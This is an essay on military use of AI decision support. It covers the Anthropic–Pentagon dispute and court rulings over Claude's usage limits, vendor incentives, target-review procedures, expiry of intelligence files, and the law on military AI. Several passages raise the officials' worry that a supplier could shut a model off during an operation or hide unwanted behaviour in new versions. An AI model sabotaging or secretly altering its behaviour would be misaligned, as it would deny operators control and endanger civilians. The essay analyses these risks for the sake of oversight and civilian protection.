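On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin later pointed out, the threat to exclude Anthropic implied that Claude was a danger, while the threat to compel supply implied that it was essential to national security.

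Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and Claude was reportedly still suggesting targets inside Maven.

Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic on 3 March under two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. The company challenged its exclusion under each law in a different court.

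| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
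| View of the government's motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |

Lin found no sign that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product, the kind of act the law at issue was meant to prevent. The government's account of the danger had also changed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment, first warned that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. On 4 March, the day after the exclusion, he had told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here".

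The appeals judges applied a broader law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. On that reading, restrictions that a supplier openly places on its product can count as a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

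The majority had a good answer to Anthropic's point that it can't reach a model once it is installed. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions whose behaviour Anthropic shapes. But any company that trains language models shapes how its new versions behave, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Anthropic differed from other companies because it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the officials' trust.

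On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

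### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The terms it published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would have applied even where those rules allowed autonomy.

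OpenAI also said that it would provide its models through the cloud, keep its own safety systems running and involve staff with security clearances. If this works as described, OpenAI might be able to block a request that Anthropic could only have forbidden in writing. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company was losing. A fair comparison would need to establish who controls the filters on a classified network and what happens when they block an urgent request.

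Less is known about other suppliers' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised the same concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He was negotiating at the time, so his statement is weak evidence of what their contracts contain.

### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Congress can change the law, courts can interpret it, and commanders answer to civilian leaders for how they follow it. If every supplier added its own rules, a headquarters using five models might have to follow five definitions of autonomous warfare. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception. An air-defence crew with two minutes to stop a missile doesn't have time to wait for a company's permission.

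Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on. This distinction is reasonable, because a general can plan around a tool she doesn't have more easily than around one that might not work.

The suppliers' best argument for limiting military use is that they know where their products are unreliable. A truck manufacturer may know that a bridge-laying vehicle becomes unstable above a certain load, which no law can change. Anthropic similarly presented its limits as based on its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon can test such a claim, and the limit should no longer be needed if later models perform well enough.

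Anthropic also had moral objections, which testing can't settle. It said that removing the restrictions would contradict its values, and its main complaint about surveillance was that the law had fallen behind. Elected officials have a much stronger claim to decide that kind of question. But a promise to use AI lawfully usually leaves the Pentagon's lawyers to judge, in secret, what is lawful. Outsiders may learn of a doubtful interpretation only after years of use, if at all.

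Neither argument requires a company to sell, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. It is harder to say what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Another supplier could rationally accept terms it considers unsafe because refusing might cost it far more than the Pentagon's business is worth.

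### Fast releases and slow tests

The Pentagon's buying rules also encourage suppliers to release models quickly and accept fewer limits on their use. The law firm Holland & Knight expects officials to choose suppliers partly by how often they update their models and how willingly they support unrestricted lawful use. Developers gain from releasing models early and integrators gain when more units use their software, but neither earns much from advising a commander to wait for more testing.

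Venture capital can strengthen this incentive in start-ups. If a fund invests $10 million in each of 20 defence companies and 15 fail completely, the other five must return $600 million, twelve times what the fund invested in them, for it to triple its money overall. Its managers will therefore look for companies that could grow very large quickly. A founder who spends two years making a modest product safer may disappoint her investors, even if she does more good for the army than a faster rival.

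Commercial pressure can encourage caution as well as haste. A supplier whose product helps to cause a disaster may lose customers, and competition can produce better checks, as when Palantir added checks to Maven after Minab. Investors also pay for experiments that a military budget might not fund. But the supplier earns revenue from every sale, while most of the harm from striking a wrong target falls on people who aren't its customers.

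Military testing follows a different timetable. Müller and colleagues want integrators to test a model rigorously, teach users how to interpret it and prepare for an emergency shutdown. Integrators may have to repeat all of this for a new model, because it can respond differently to the same records and instructions. If the work takes six weeks and the Pentagon wants the model within 30 days of its public release, the integrator has to start before the release or skip some of the work. Early access from the developer would allow enough time, but the model might still change after testing begins.

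The 30-day target also weakens the government's position in court. Officials worry that a supplier could hide unwanted behaviour in a new version, yet they reward suppliers for delivering them quickly, which leaves less time to detect such behaviour. A slower schedule would protect officials against sabotage and, more usefully, ordinary mistakes.

### Staffing, thresholds and tempo

Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and spying on Americans would hardly have affected the most important decisions made with AI support, even if the Pentagon had accepted both. A headquarters that spends 20 seconds on each target isn't waging autonomous warfare, because a person still approves every strike, and it isn't spying on Americans. Central Command could have attacked the school in Minab without breaking either limit.

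A contract could set stricter conditions, such as a minimum number of reviewers or a maximum number of nominations per reviewer. In the invented headquarters, a maximum of 20 nominations a day for each of the 20 reviewers would limit the total to 400. Software can count how many reviewers have logged in, but a supplier that can't see prompts also can't see whether they are reading the nominations.

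The integrator has more control because it designs the screens. It could hide candidates below a chosen score, or keep the approval button inactive until a reviewer has opened a recent image. These defaults might slow hurried staff and remind them of a check they had forgotten. But a commander under pressure can order the integrator to change the settings, and tired reviewers can open an image without looking at it. An army can also build its own software, as Israeli intelligence apparently did with Lavender, and then no outside supplier has a say in the threshold.

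The Pentagon is unlikely to let a company dictate how many analysts it employs, given how strongly it reacted to Anthropic's two restrictions. Suppliers can do more to help commanders who already want careful checks, by making those checks quicker and harder to forget, but they have much less influence over a commander who wants the checks removed.

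## How can command be reorganised to keep judgement at higher speed?

A military, unlike its suppliers, can change who reviews a target, what blocks an attack, and which decisions commanders make before the fighting starts. Most of these changes need little new technology. They require time or staff, however, and there is little public evidence on how well they work.

### Which decisions have to be fast?

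The obvious objection to more checking is that delay can also get people killed. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, goes further and argues that systems which rely on humans will perform worse as decisions become more numerous and complex. On that view, another human check may only add another point of failure.

The objection is strong for missile defence, where the enemy sets the deadline. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that automated air defences can already complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand.

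A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so the hurry to bomb it often comes from the attacker's own schedule. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI highlights a single building on a crowded targeting screen when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. If that building is a warehouse, the aircraft can return to base, refuel and come back.

Waiting still carries risks. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the warehouse's file is wrong, a day of checking would catch four in five such errors, and a mistaken strike would kill 50 people. The check then saves two lives on average (0.05 × 0.8 × 50). It does more harm than good only if leaving the warehouse standing for another day would lead to more than two deaths. That could be true if crews are loading missiles there tonight, but a commander should have evidence of it before she skips the check.

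Mobile launchers are the difficult cases in between, because they may vanish within minutes and may also be parked beside a house.

### Deciding in advance

When an attack leaves no time to think, people can do some of the thinking earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous system. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

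A directive would state which missions the system may carry out, in what terrain and weather, and with how much risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and list the records the system must keep for later review. The commander who signs it would need to know the system in detail. She would learn this by rehearsing in simulations that run at human speed, with fast cyber defences slowed down and long undersea patrols sped up.

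The medical comparison also gives reason for doubt. Devitt cites plenty of evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients can't foresee every situation. She replies that commanders can restrict a machine to the few functions they can plan for. This is sensible, but she hasn't tested the method she proposes.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from military practice instead in *Meaningful Human Command*, a later chapter with the same main title. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", which they take to mean that an operator oversees a system directly and can intervene. They argue that this kind of control wastes the machine's speed and fails when the radio link is lost. They propose that the commander state her intent, set limits, and specify which events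 require the machine to report back.

In one fictional example, a vehicle carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits or if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle requests approval, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when she hears about it.

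Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as good initiative. It probably is for an ambulance, but it would be alarming for an attack, because the commander's limit failed just when nobody could enforce it. A directive on the use of force therefore needs to define what silence means, and for a planned strike it should mean no attack.

The same form of order can cover an officer who uses decision-support software. A commander might let a duty officer approve a strike on a launcher if two independent sensors identify it, it is on an open road, and no building stands within 300 metres. If a building is closer, the officer must ask the commander, and if he can't reach her, he must let the launcher go. The rule adds no time to the easy cases, but some launchers will escape.

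A rule set in advance should also lapse when conditions change. The Army's automatic settings for Patriot suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot crews used them with many friendly aircraft overhead.

### Sorting targets by doubt and by who is nearby

Checking isolated targets such as radars quickly gives reviewers more time to check buildings in towns, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A headquarters therefore needs separate queues for quick and slow reviews.

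The choice between a quick check and a slow review has to rest on evidence other than the target's label. Otherwise, a clinic that an old file lists as a barracks will get the quick check. A target should get a slow review if its file is old, its sources disagree, its score is close to the decision threshold, the site has visibly changed, or there are homes within range of the blast.

Someone must also check the quick queue. Suppose it takes 900 targets a day and reviewers pick 30 at random for a full 30-minute check, which takes 15 hours of staff time a day. If 1 percent of the targets in the queue are wrong, the reviewers will find about two mistakes a week. That is enough to show over a month or so whether the sorting works, but the reviewers will not catch most of the other wrong targets in time.

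Sorting targets into fast and slow review queues helps most in deserts and at sea, where few targets are near homes. In a city like Gaza, nearly every target is near homes, so nearly all of them would go to the slow queue. A commander there can only add reviewers or strike fewer targets, and will be tempted to narrow the definition of "near" so that fewer targets need slow review.

### "Could we?" and "should we?"

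In British targeting doctrine, according to Summers, the legal adviser considers whether the force could strike the target under international law, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, split a coalition, or lead local people to stop supplying the force with intelligence.

Summers points out that no fixed rule settles the second question. Software can show a lawyer the no-strike list or the predicted blast, but it can't easily estimate for a policy adviser how much a neighbouring government's anger matters. If one officer answers both questions under pressure, that officer can easily treat legal clearance as settling both.

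The separation takes a lot of time if the policy adviser has to consider a thousand targets one by one. She could instead decide in advance on whole classes, such as radar sites far from any border, and look individually at targets in the slow queue. Summers gives no measurements of what the British arrangement achieves, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. The arrangement would at least have given somebody the job of questioning Israel's standing limit of 20 civilian deaths for any fighter.

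### Intelligence that expires

The strike on the school in Minab is a good argument for blocking attacks based on outdated intelligence files, instead of only issuing a warning. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike*, citing The New York Times, reports that officers are expected to consult newer images from another agency when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information is out of date. Neither that rule nor the warnings The New Arab describes stopped the strike.

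With an expiry date, each file would instead carry the date of its newest evidence, and the software would keep the building off strike lists once that evidence was too old. An analyst could renew the file only by attaching newer evidence. Each building would need a separate renewal, because several reviewers had looked at the Minab site over the years without correcting the entry.

The cost depends on the number of files and how long each stays valid:

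renewals per day = files ÷ lifetime in days

With 10,000 files and a limit of 90 days, analysts must renew about 111 files a day. If a renewal means comparing two images and looking at a public map, it takes perhaps five minutes, and one person can finish the day's files in a little over nine hours. If it takes 30 minutes, the job needs six people working the same hours. That is a small staff for a large military, and most of the work would happen in peacetime.

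One time limit won't suit every fact in a file. A runway will probably still be a runway in a year, but the use of a warehouse can change in a month. The number of people in a house can change overnight, so an estimate of who is inside might need to expire within hours.

Technology is not the main obstacle. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes functions in decision-support systems that flag the age of data and prompt further checks, although Palantir added some of Maven's checks only after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that Central Command had tightened its procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The most important detail is whether an old file now blocks a strike there or only produces a better warning.

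A commander will sometimes have good reason to override the block, but she should have to do it one building at a time, under her own name and with a written reason. If she could renew all expired files at once with a single button, the block would again be only a warning.

### Can software check for civilians?

The prototype AI assistant from the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians could make such checks much faster. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) explains that the centre added its own knowledge of civilian harm to AskSage, the Army's AI platform, and tested a connection to Maven with a company's help. In the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, civil affairs staff, who deal with the civilian side of operations, used the assistant to cut the time they took to validate information about civilians by 97 percent. Three other Army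 corps then asked for improved versions.

If the work used to take ten hours, it now takes 18 minutes, but the department gives neither figure. It also gives no error rate, so the assistant may have missed many schools or none. The labour saved may be smaller than the time saved, because much of the original time could have been spent waiting for email replies. Staff who validate existing information may also miss a school that nobody has recorded.

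The exercise may also have been too easy. In the same report, the department says the centre found that military exercises represented civilians unrealistically, which it called a "ubiquitous gap". If Scarlet Dragon had this fault, the assistant handled few of the unclear cases that would arise in a real town.

A better test would hide schools, clinics and crowded shelters among the targets and count how many the staff find with and without the assistant. It would have to be large, because staff who find all of 30 hidden schools with the assistant could still miss one in ten in the long run. To be reasonably confident that they miss fewer than one in 100, testers would need them to find about 300 schools without a miss.

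Until someone runs such a test, commanders could use the assistant only to add scrutiny. If it finds signs of a school, the target goes to the slow queue. If it finds nothing, the target gets the same review as before. This gives up most of the 97 percent, but if the assistant misses a school, its mistake does no harm unless reviewers check less carefully because it found nothing. They might well do so, as people in the automation experiments did.

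### Reviewers who can stop an attack

An independent reviewer should have the authority to stop a planned strike, because a doubt is useful only if somebody can act on it. The stop should hold until a named senior officer overrules it in writing. Someone outside the staff that runs the attacks should evaluate the reviewer's performance. She also needs evidence from outside the database that everyone else uses.

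The military has tried something close to this. The department reports that Central Command brought red-team analysts and specialists in the civilian environment into its targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, part of the campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. The department doesn't report whether these analysts and specialists could stop a strike or how often they changed one.

Such people also have to be in place before a campaign begins. During the 2025 air campaign in Yemen, the centre planned to send extra staff to the team at Central Command that assesses civilian harm, but the campaign ended before they could go. The staff cuts have since made that kind of help harder to provide.

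Independent reviewers will sometimes be wrong. If they stop ten of 100 doubtful targets and four of the ten are mistakes, they have delayed six lawful strikes to prevent four unlawful or useless ones. That seems worthwhile when the targets are fixed buildings. A reviewer who stopped 50 strikes to catch the same four mistakes would soon frustrate the commander and probably lose her own authority.

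### Training the whole team

Militaries tend to certify individuals, but errors often pass between people who each did their job properly. In June 2025 the centre ran a week-long classified course to certify staff who assess civilian harm. They studied how forces misidentify targets, and finished by applying their methods to a large war. The course is useful preparation for a specialist, but it doesn't show whether an analyst, a lawyer and a commander who have never worked together will notice that each is relying on another's check.

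Testers could hide false files in a team's queue, as suggested earlier for Scarlet Dragon, while the people who will work together use their actual software at the speed their commander plans. The team would pass only if it caught enough of the false files. If it caught nine in ten at 100 targets a day and half at 300, the commander would know how much less reliably it catches errors at the higher speed.

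Training can also save time in battle. Devitt cites research in which people who had practised with uncertain information made faster decisions later. An officer who already knows what a score of 80 means doesn't have to work it out during an attack.

A team that receives a new model every 30 days and needs a week to test each one spends nearly a quarter of its time on certification. A force could test small updates for an hour on standard cases and keep the full week for changes that affect how the software finds or ranks targets. It might also choose to take new models less often.

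### What a log can reveal

Software can record how long each reviewer spent on a target, what she opened and whether she rejected the target, and doing so adds almost no time. An Australian government paper that Devitt cites requires an auditable trail of decisions for autonomous weapons.

Suppose earlier samples suggest that 5 percent of nominations are wrong, and a competent reviewer catches half of these. She should then reject about five targets in every 200. The chance that she would reject none is 0.975 to the power of 200, or about 0.6 percent. If she approves 200 in a row, either the nominations have become much better or she has stopped checking. Fully reviewing a few of the targets she approved would show which.

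Like strike counts, these figures would be dangerous as goals. If a commander demands ten minutes for each target, reviewers will keep the file open that long without studying it. The figures work better as a reason to look more closely, and someone other than the commander should also see them.

A headquarters that logs its reviews also needs a record of results. Otherwise, it can learn that its reviews are getting shorter but not whether more civilians are dying as a result. After the Pentagon dropped its database of civilian harm, the centre began to look for substitutes among existing systems.

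### Headquarters or the unit?

All these arrangements depend on who has authority. Most Western militaries say they practise mission command, in which a commander explains what she wants to achieve and lets her subordinates decide how. The idea goes back to 19th-century Prussia, where distances and speeds had grown too great for one general to direct a whole battle.

AI can help to centralise command or to delegate it. The essay *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that a seemingly complete picture of the battlefield may tempt senior officers to manage every action themselves, while software on the front line can help small units decide alone. It quotes the French Army's complaint that some centralising digital tools "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*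 (2024) adds that large headquarters in Ukraine have become easy targets, which is another reason to delegate.

China starts from more central control. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) expect China to adopt mission command unevenly. They report that some Chinese military researchers favour it because they expect data to overwhelm human decision-makers, but that the leadership strongly prefers political control through centralised command. One possible result of uneven adoption is "skip-echelon command", in which senior commanders bypass the units between them and the front because officers in the middle don't trust their subordinates.

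The contrast with the West is less sharp in practice. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) finds that Chinese forces combine central strategic direction with some initiative for battlefield commanders, and appear to train for this mixture. Chinese buyers also want many of the same tools. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for AI decision support, partly to speed up decisions. But these requests don't show who will use the software to control whom. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership might use AI-enabled command to bypass those who are disloyal.

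Neither delegating nor centralising command is inherently safer for civilians. In Gaza, the Israeli leadership gave mid-ranking officers the power to endanger up to 20 civilians, which made far more strikes possible. Centralising can be just as harmful if a general who has never seen the town sends coordinates directly to a gun crew, bypassing the staff who would have questioned them.

Only a few senior commanders should be able to loosen a threshold or raise a limit on civilian deaths, and their superiors should be able to see when they do. The power to stop a planned strike should extend as far down the ranks as possible, because the person who notices children at a gate may be a sergeant watching a video. This arrangement slows decisions, but mostly those about doubtful targets.

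### A stale file on a fixed building

Suppose a target database lists a building in the corner of an enemy naval base as a naval store. The newest evidence in its file is nine years old. Since then, the navy has walled the building off and a school has moved in. War is three days away, and the building is on a draft list of 1,000 targets.

| Step | What happens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The file is past its limit, so the software keeps the building off the strike list | Seconds |
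| Renewal | An analyst compares last month's image with the old one and sees a new wall, a separate gate and a painted pitch | 5 minutes |
| Sorting | The image no longer fits the label, so the building goes to the slow queue | Seconds |
| Detailed review | An independent reviewer searches public maps and other agencies' notes, and finds the school | 2 hours, or a day if she has to wait for a reply |
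| Stop | She blocks the strike, and staff put the school on the no-strike list | Minutes |
| Correction | The agency that owns the record changes the label, and analysts recheck the other buildings filed under the same base | A day |

If the building had still been a store, the new image might have shown naval trucks at the door. The analyst would have renewed the file in five minutes, and the legal and policy advisers could have considered it the same afternoon. American planners already allow 72 hours for deliberate air strikes, so even a day of review could run alongside the rest of the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope software will shorten that cycle considerably. If it shrinks to a few hours, the review may become the slowest step and the first one a commander wants to cut.

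The process also has to cover the whole list. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 files have expired. At five minutes each, seven people can go through them in one ten-hour day. If one in ten then needs a two-hour review, another 16 people can finish those in a day. A headquarters could find these 23 people if it decided to do so before the last evening.

The review could still fail if clouds hid the site for a week, or if the school used rooms that looked like a store from above. The reviewer would then have to keep blocking the strike without proof that the building was a school, and the commander might override her. But the commander would have to sign for that building individually, beside a note that the newest evidence about it was nine years old.

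## Should law regulate the organisation as well as the technology?

A commander who appoints independent reviewers or sets expiry dates for old files can later undo those measures, and so can her successor. If the law required the measures, she would have to break it or get it changed before she could drop them. Most existing rules on military AI leave her free to choose, because they concern weapons or state her duties in general terms.

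### What the existing rules cover

| Rule | What or whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | States that acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Lawyers disagree about software that only advises | Treaty |
| Duty of precaution, Article 57 of the same treaty | People who plan or decide on attacks | Yes | Treaty and custom |
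| Command responsibility | Commanders whose subordinates commit war crimes | Yes | Treaty and custom |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Not unless the software is part of a weapon | Department policy |
| Britain's JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence's use of AI | Yes | Ministry policy |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | States that endorse it | Yes | None |
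| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No | None until states agree on a text |
| General Assembly Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Nobody, since they only organise discussion | Yes | None |

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined it, but they accept many of its rules as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

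The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it covers a guided missile but not software that only puts a target on a list. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Pentagon's three categories of weapon (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous), which depend on how much control an operator has over the weapon. A headquarters that approves a thousand machine-generated target nominations a day could therefore be using weapons in the same category as one that approves ten.

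The current text dates from January 2023. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a fast revision cut testing or human judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complains that the phrase about human judgement is not clearly defined and that the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

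Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further and argues that Hegseth's January strategy apparently removed the requirement. That is doubtful, because leaving a rule out of a strategy doesn't cancel the directive that contains it, and Trump would hardly have ordered an update to a directive that was no longer in force.

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across the ministry, makes named senior officers responsible for it, and requires them to manage ethical risks throughout a system's life. It would therefore apply to Asgard, a prototype targeting system that British forces tried in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the ministry presented Asgard as able to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days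 to minutes. Naming a responsible officer is a rule about the organisation, but JSP 936 doesn't say how many people must check targets when the cycle is that short. Ministers can also change these rules without asking Parliament.

The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. Human Rights Watch objects that such documents do not go beyond "responsibility" and may obscure duties that states already have.

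At the United Nations, diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons, and they discuss other military AI in the General Assembly. In Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, the Assembly asked states for their views on military AI throughout its life cycle, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute notes that the later consultations on autonomous weapons did not use those views. Resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. States have so far discussed decision support there but have not agreed any rules on it.

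### How approved software can lead to an unlawful attack

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider its normal or expected use. They don't have to foresee every misuse, since even an ordinary rifle can be used unlawfully, for example to shoot a prisoner.

Suppose reviewers assess software that nominates buildings as missile stores. In tests, one nomination in ten is wrong, but the army plans to have an analyst and a lawyer spend an hour on each, so the reviewers approve the software. A year later, a commander lowers the decision threshold. Four nominations in ten are now wrong, and each check lasts four minutes instead of an hour. If she attacks a home without a proper check, the attack may be unlawful, although nobody has altered the software and the approval still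 stands.

Assaad and Dorsey want states to repeat reviews when software changes or when people find new uses for it. Their example is Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool through operators' experiments. An approval for the original use may not cover the later one. But even repeated reviews would miss the four-minute check unless reviewers count the threshold and the staffing as part of the "method of warfare". The treaty's wording allows that reading, which would make Article 36 partly a rule about organisations.

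The duty of precaution comes closer to regulating tempo. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and "feasible" means what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander with 20 reviewers and 1,000 nominated targets a day might say that a 30-minute check of each was impossible. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't excuse a missing precaution with time pressure it created itself. On that reading, the commander should have attacked at most the 400 targets her staff could check.

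This is persuasive for fixed buildings, where she could have waited, but it is an interpretation that a government at war may reject. It is harder to derive a duty to hire analysts years before a war. The treaty does require "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, but a court is unlikely to read that phrase as requiring a specific number of staff.

Command responsibility makes a commander liable if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Assaad and Dorsey stress that this holds whatever technology she uses. But it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If an analyst trusts an AI system's label, a lawyer trusts the analyst and a commander trusts them both, each may have made an honest mistake, leaving nobody to prosecute. The state may still be responsible for the unlawful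 attack, though foreign victims seldom find a court that will hear their claim.

Soldiers also need more specific guidance than a general duty. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education, finds that Australia's partners word their policies on human judgement in three different ways. It offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine doesn't yet include any.

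### The argument for regulating organisations

The case for going beyond rules on technology has three premises:

1. The same system can cause very different amounts of harm under different rules and staffing.
2. Rules about the system alone don't fix those rules and that staffing.
3. Law can fix them.

If all three are true, lawmakers who regulate only the technology leave out a cause of harm that they could have reduced.

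Harm probably varies with the organisation, although nobody has measured the difference reliably. Some Israeli units reportedly accepted Lavender's identification of a man as a militant while others required further proof, but no one has published civilian deaths for each kind of unit. American Patriot crews shot down no further friendly aircraft after the Air Force withdrew their permission to fire, but this may be luck, because the war's main fighting lasted only a few more weeks. Thresholds provide firmer evidence, because a looser setting flags more of the wrong people regardless of other factors.

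A technical standard can leave the way an organisation uses the technology unregulated. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin that would let the defence secretary waive its ban on autonomous lethal force only if, among other conditions, the machine made no more errors than trained people. Suppose a legislature applied that test to software that nominates targets. Analysts who handle 100 targets a day and get 5 percent wrong make five mistakes a day. Software that gets 4 percent wrong would pass the test, but at 1,000 targets a day it would make 40 mistakes.

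A regulator could avoid this by approving the software only for a stated number of nominations per reviewer. That would work, but the rule would no longer cover technology alone. So the disagreement is partly about labels, since good technical reviews have to address the people who will use the product.

Law can state such requirements. Congress already sets numbers for the armed forces in great detail. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, has sections on a minimum fleet of P-8A patrol aircraft, on limits to cuts in MQ-9 drones and on keeping F-22 fighters in service. Requiring a minimum number of target reviewers would be no more unusual. It is much harder to say whether a department would obey.

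### When a human overseer makes things worse

Many rules try to regulate the organisation with a single requirement, that a human must decide. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, criticises this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies on algorithms in civilian government, such as those that advise courts, with research on how people use such advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They miss the algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it they are often wrong.

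Green thinks the requirement can then do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the clerk who was supposed to catch its errors. An army could buy unreliable targeting software, give an officer four minutes per target, and reassure the public by truthfully announcing that a human makes every decision, even though the officer would catch very few errors.

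Green would place the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its overseers can do their job, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

Green's evidence comes from civilian life, and human checks aren't always so weak. The West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice in the easier rounds of their experiment. A sergeant who sees children at a gate can also stop an attack that would have gone ahead on statistics alone. Green's demand is still reasonable, because the army could run the test and show how many planted errors its officers catch. Public review would be harder. Legislators with security clearances could stand in for the public, but voters couldn't follow their debate.

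### What technical rules do better

One technical standard can apply to every unit, including those with careless commanders, and engineers can test software against it before anyone depends on it. According to Just Security, an early version of Maven recognised tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30 percent. A rule that software must match trained people would have kept that version out of target identification without requiring inspectors to judge anyone's work habits.

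Better tests can also reveal problems in how people work with machines. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how operators interact with the system. Running those tests at wartime speed would provide much of the information needed to write a rule on staffing.

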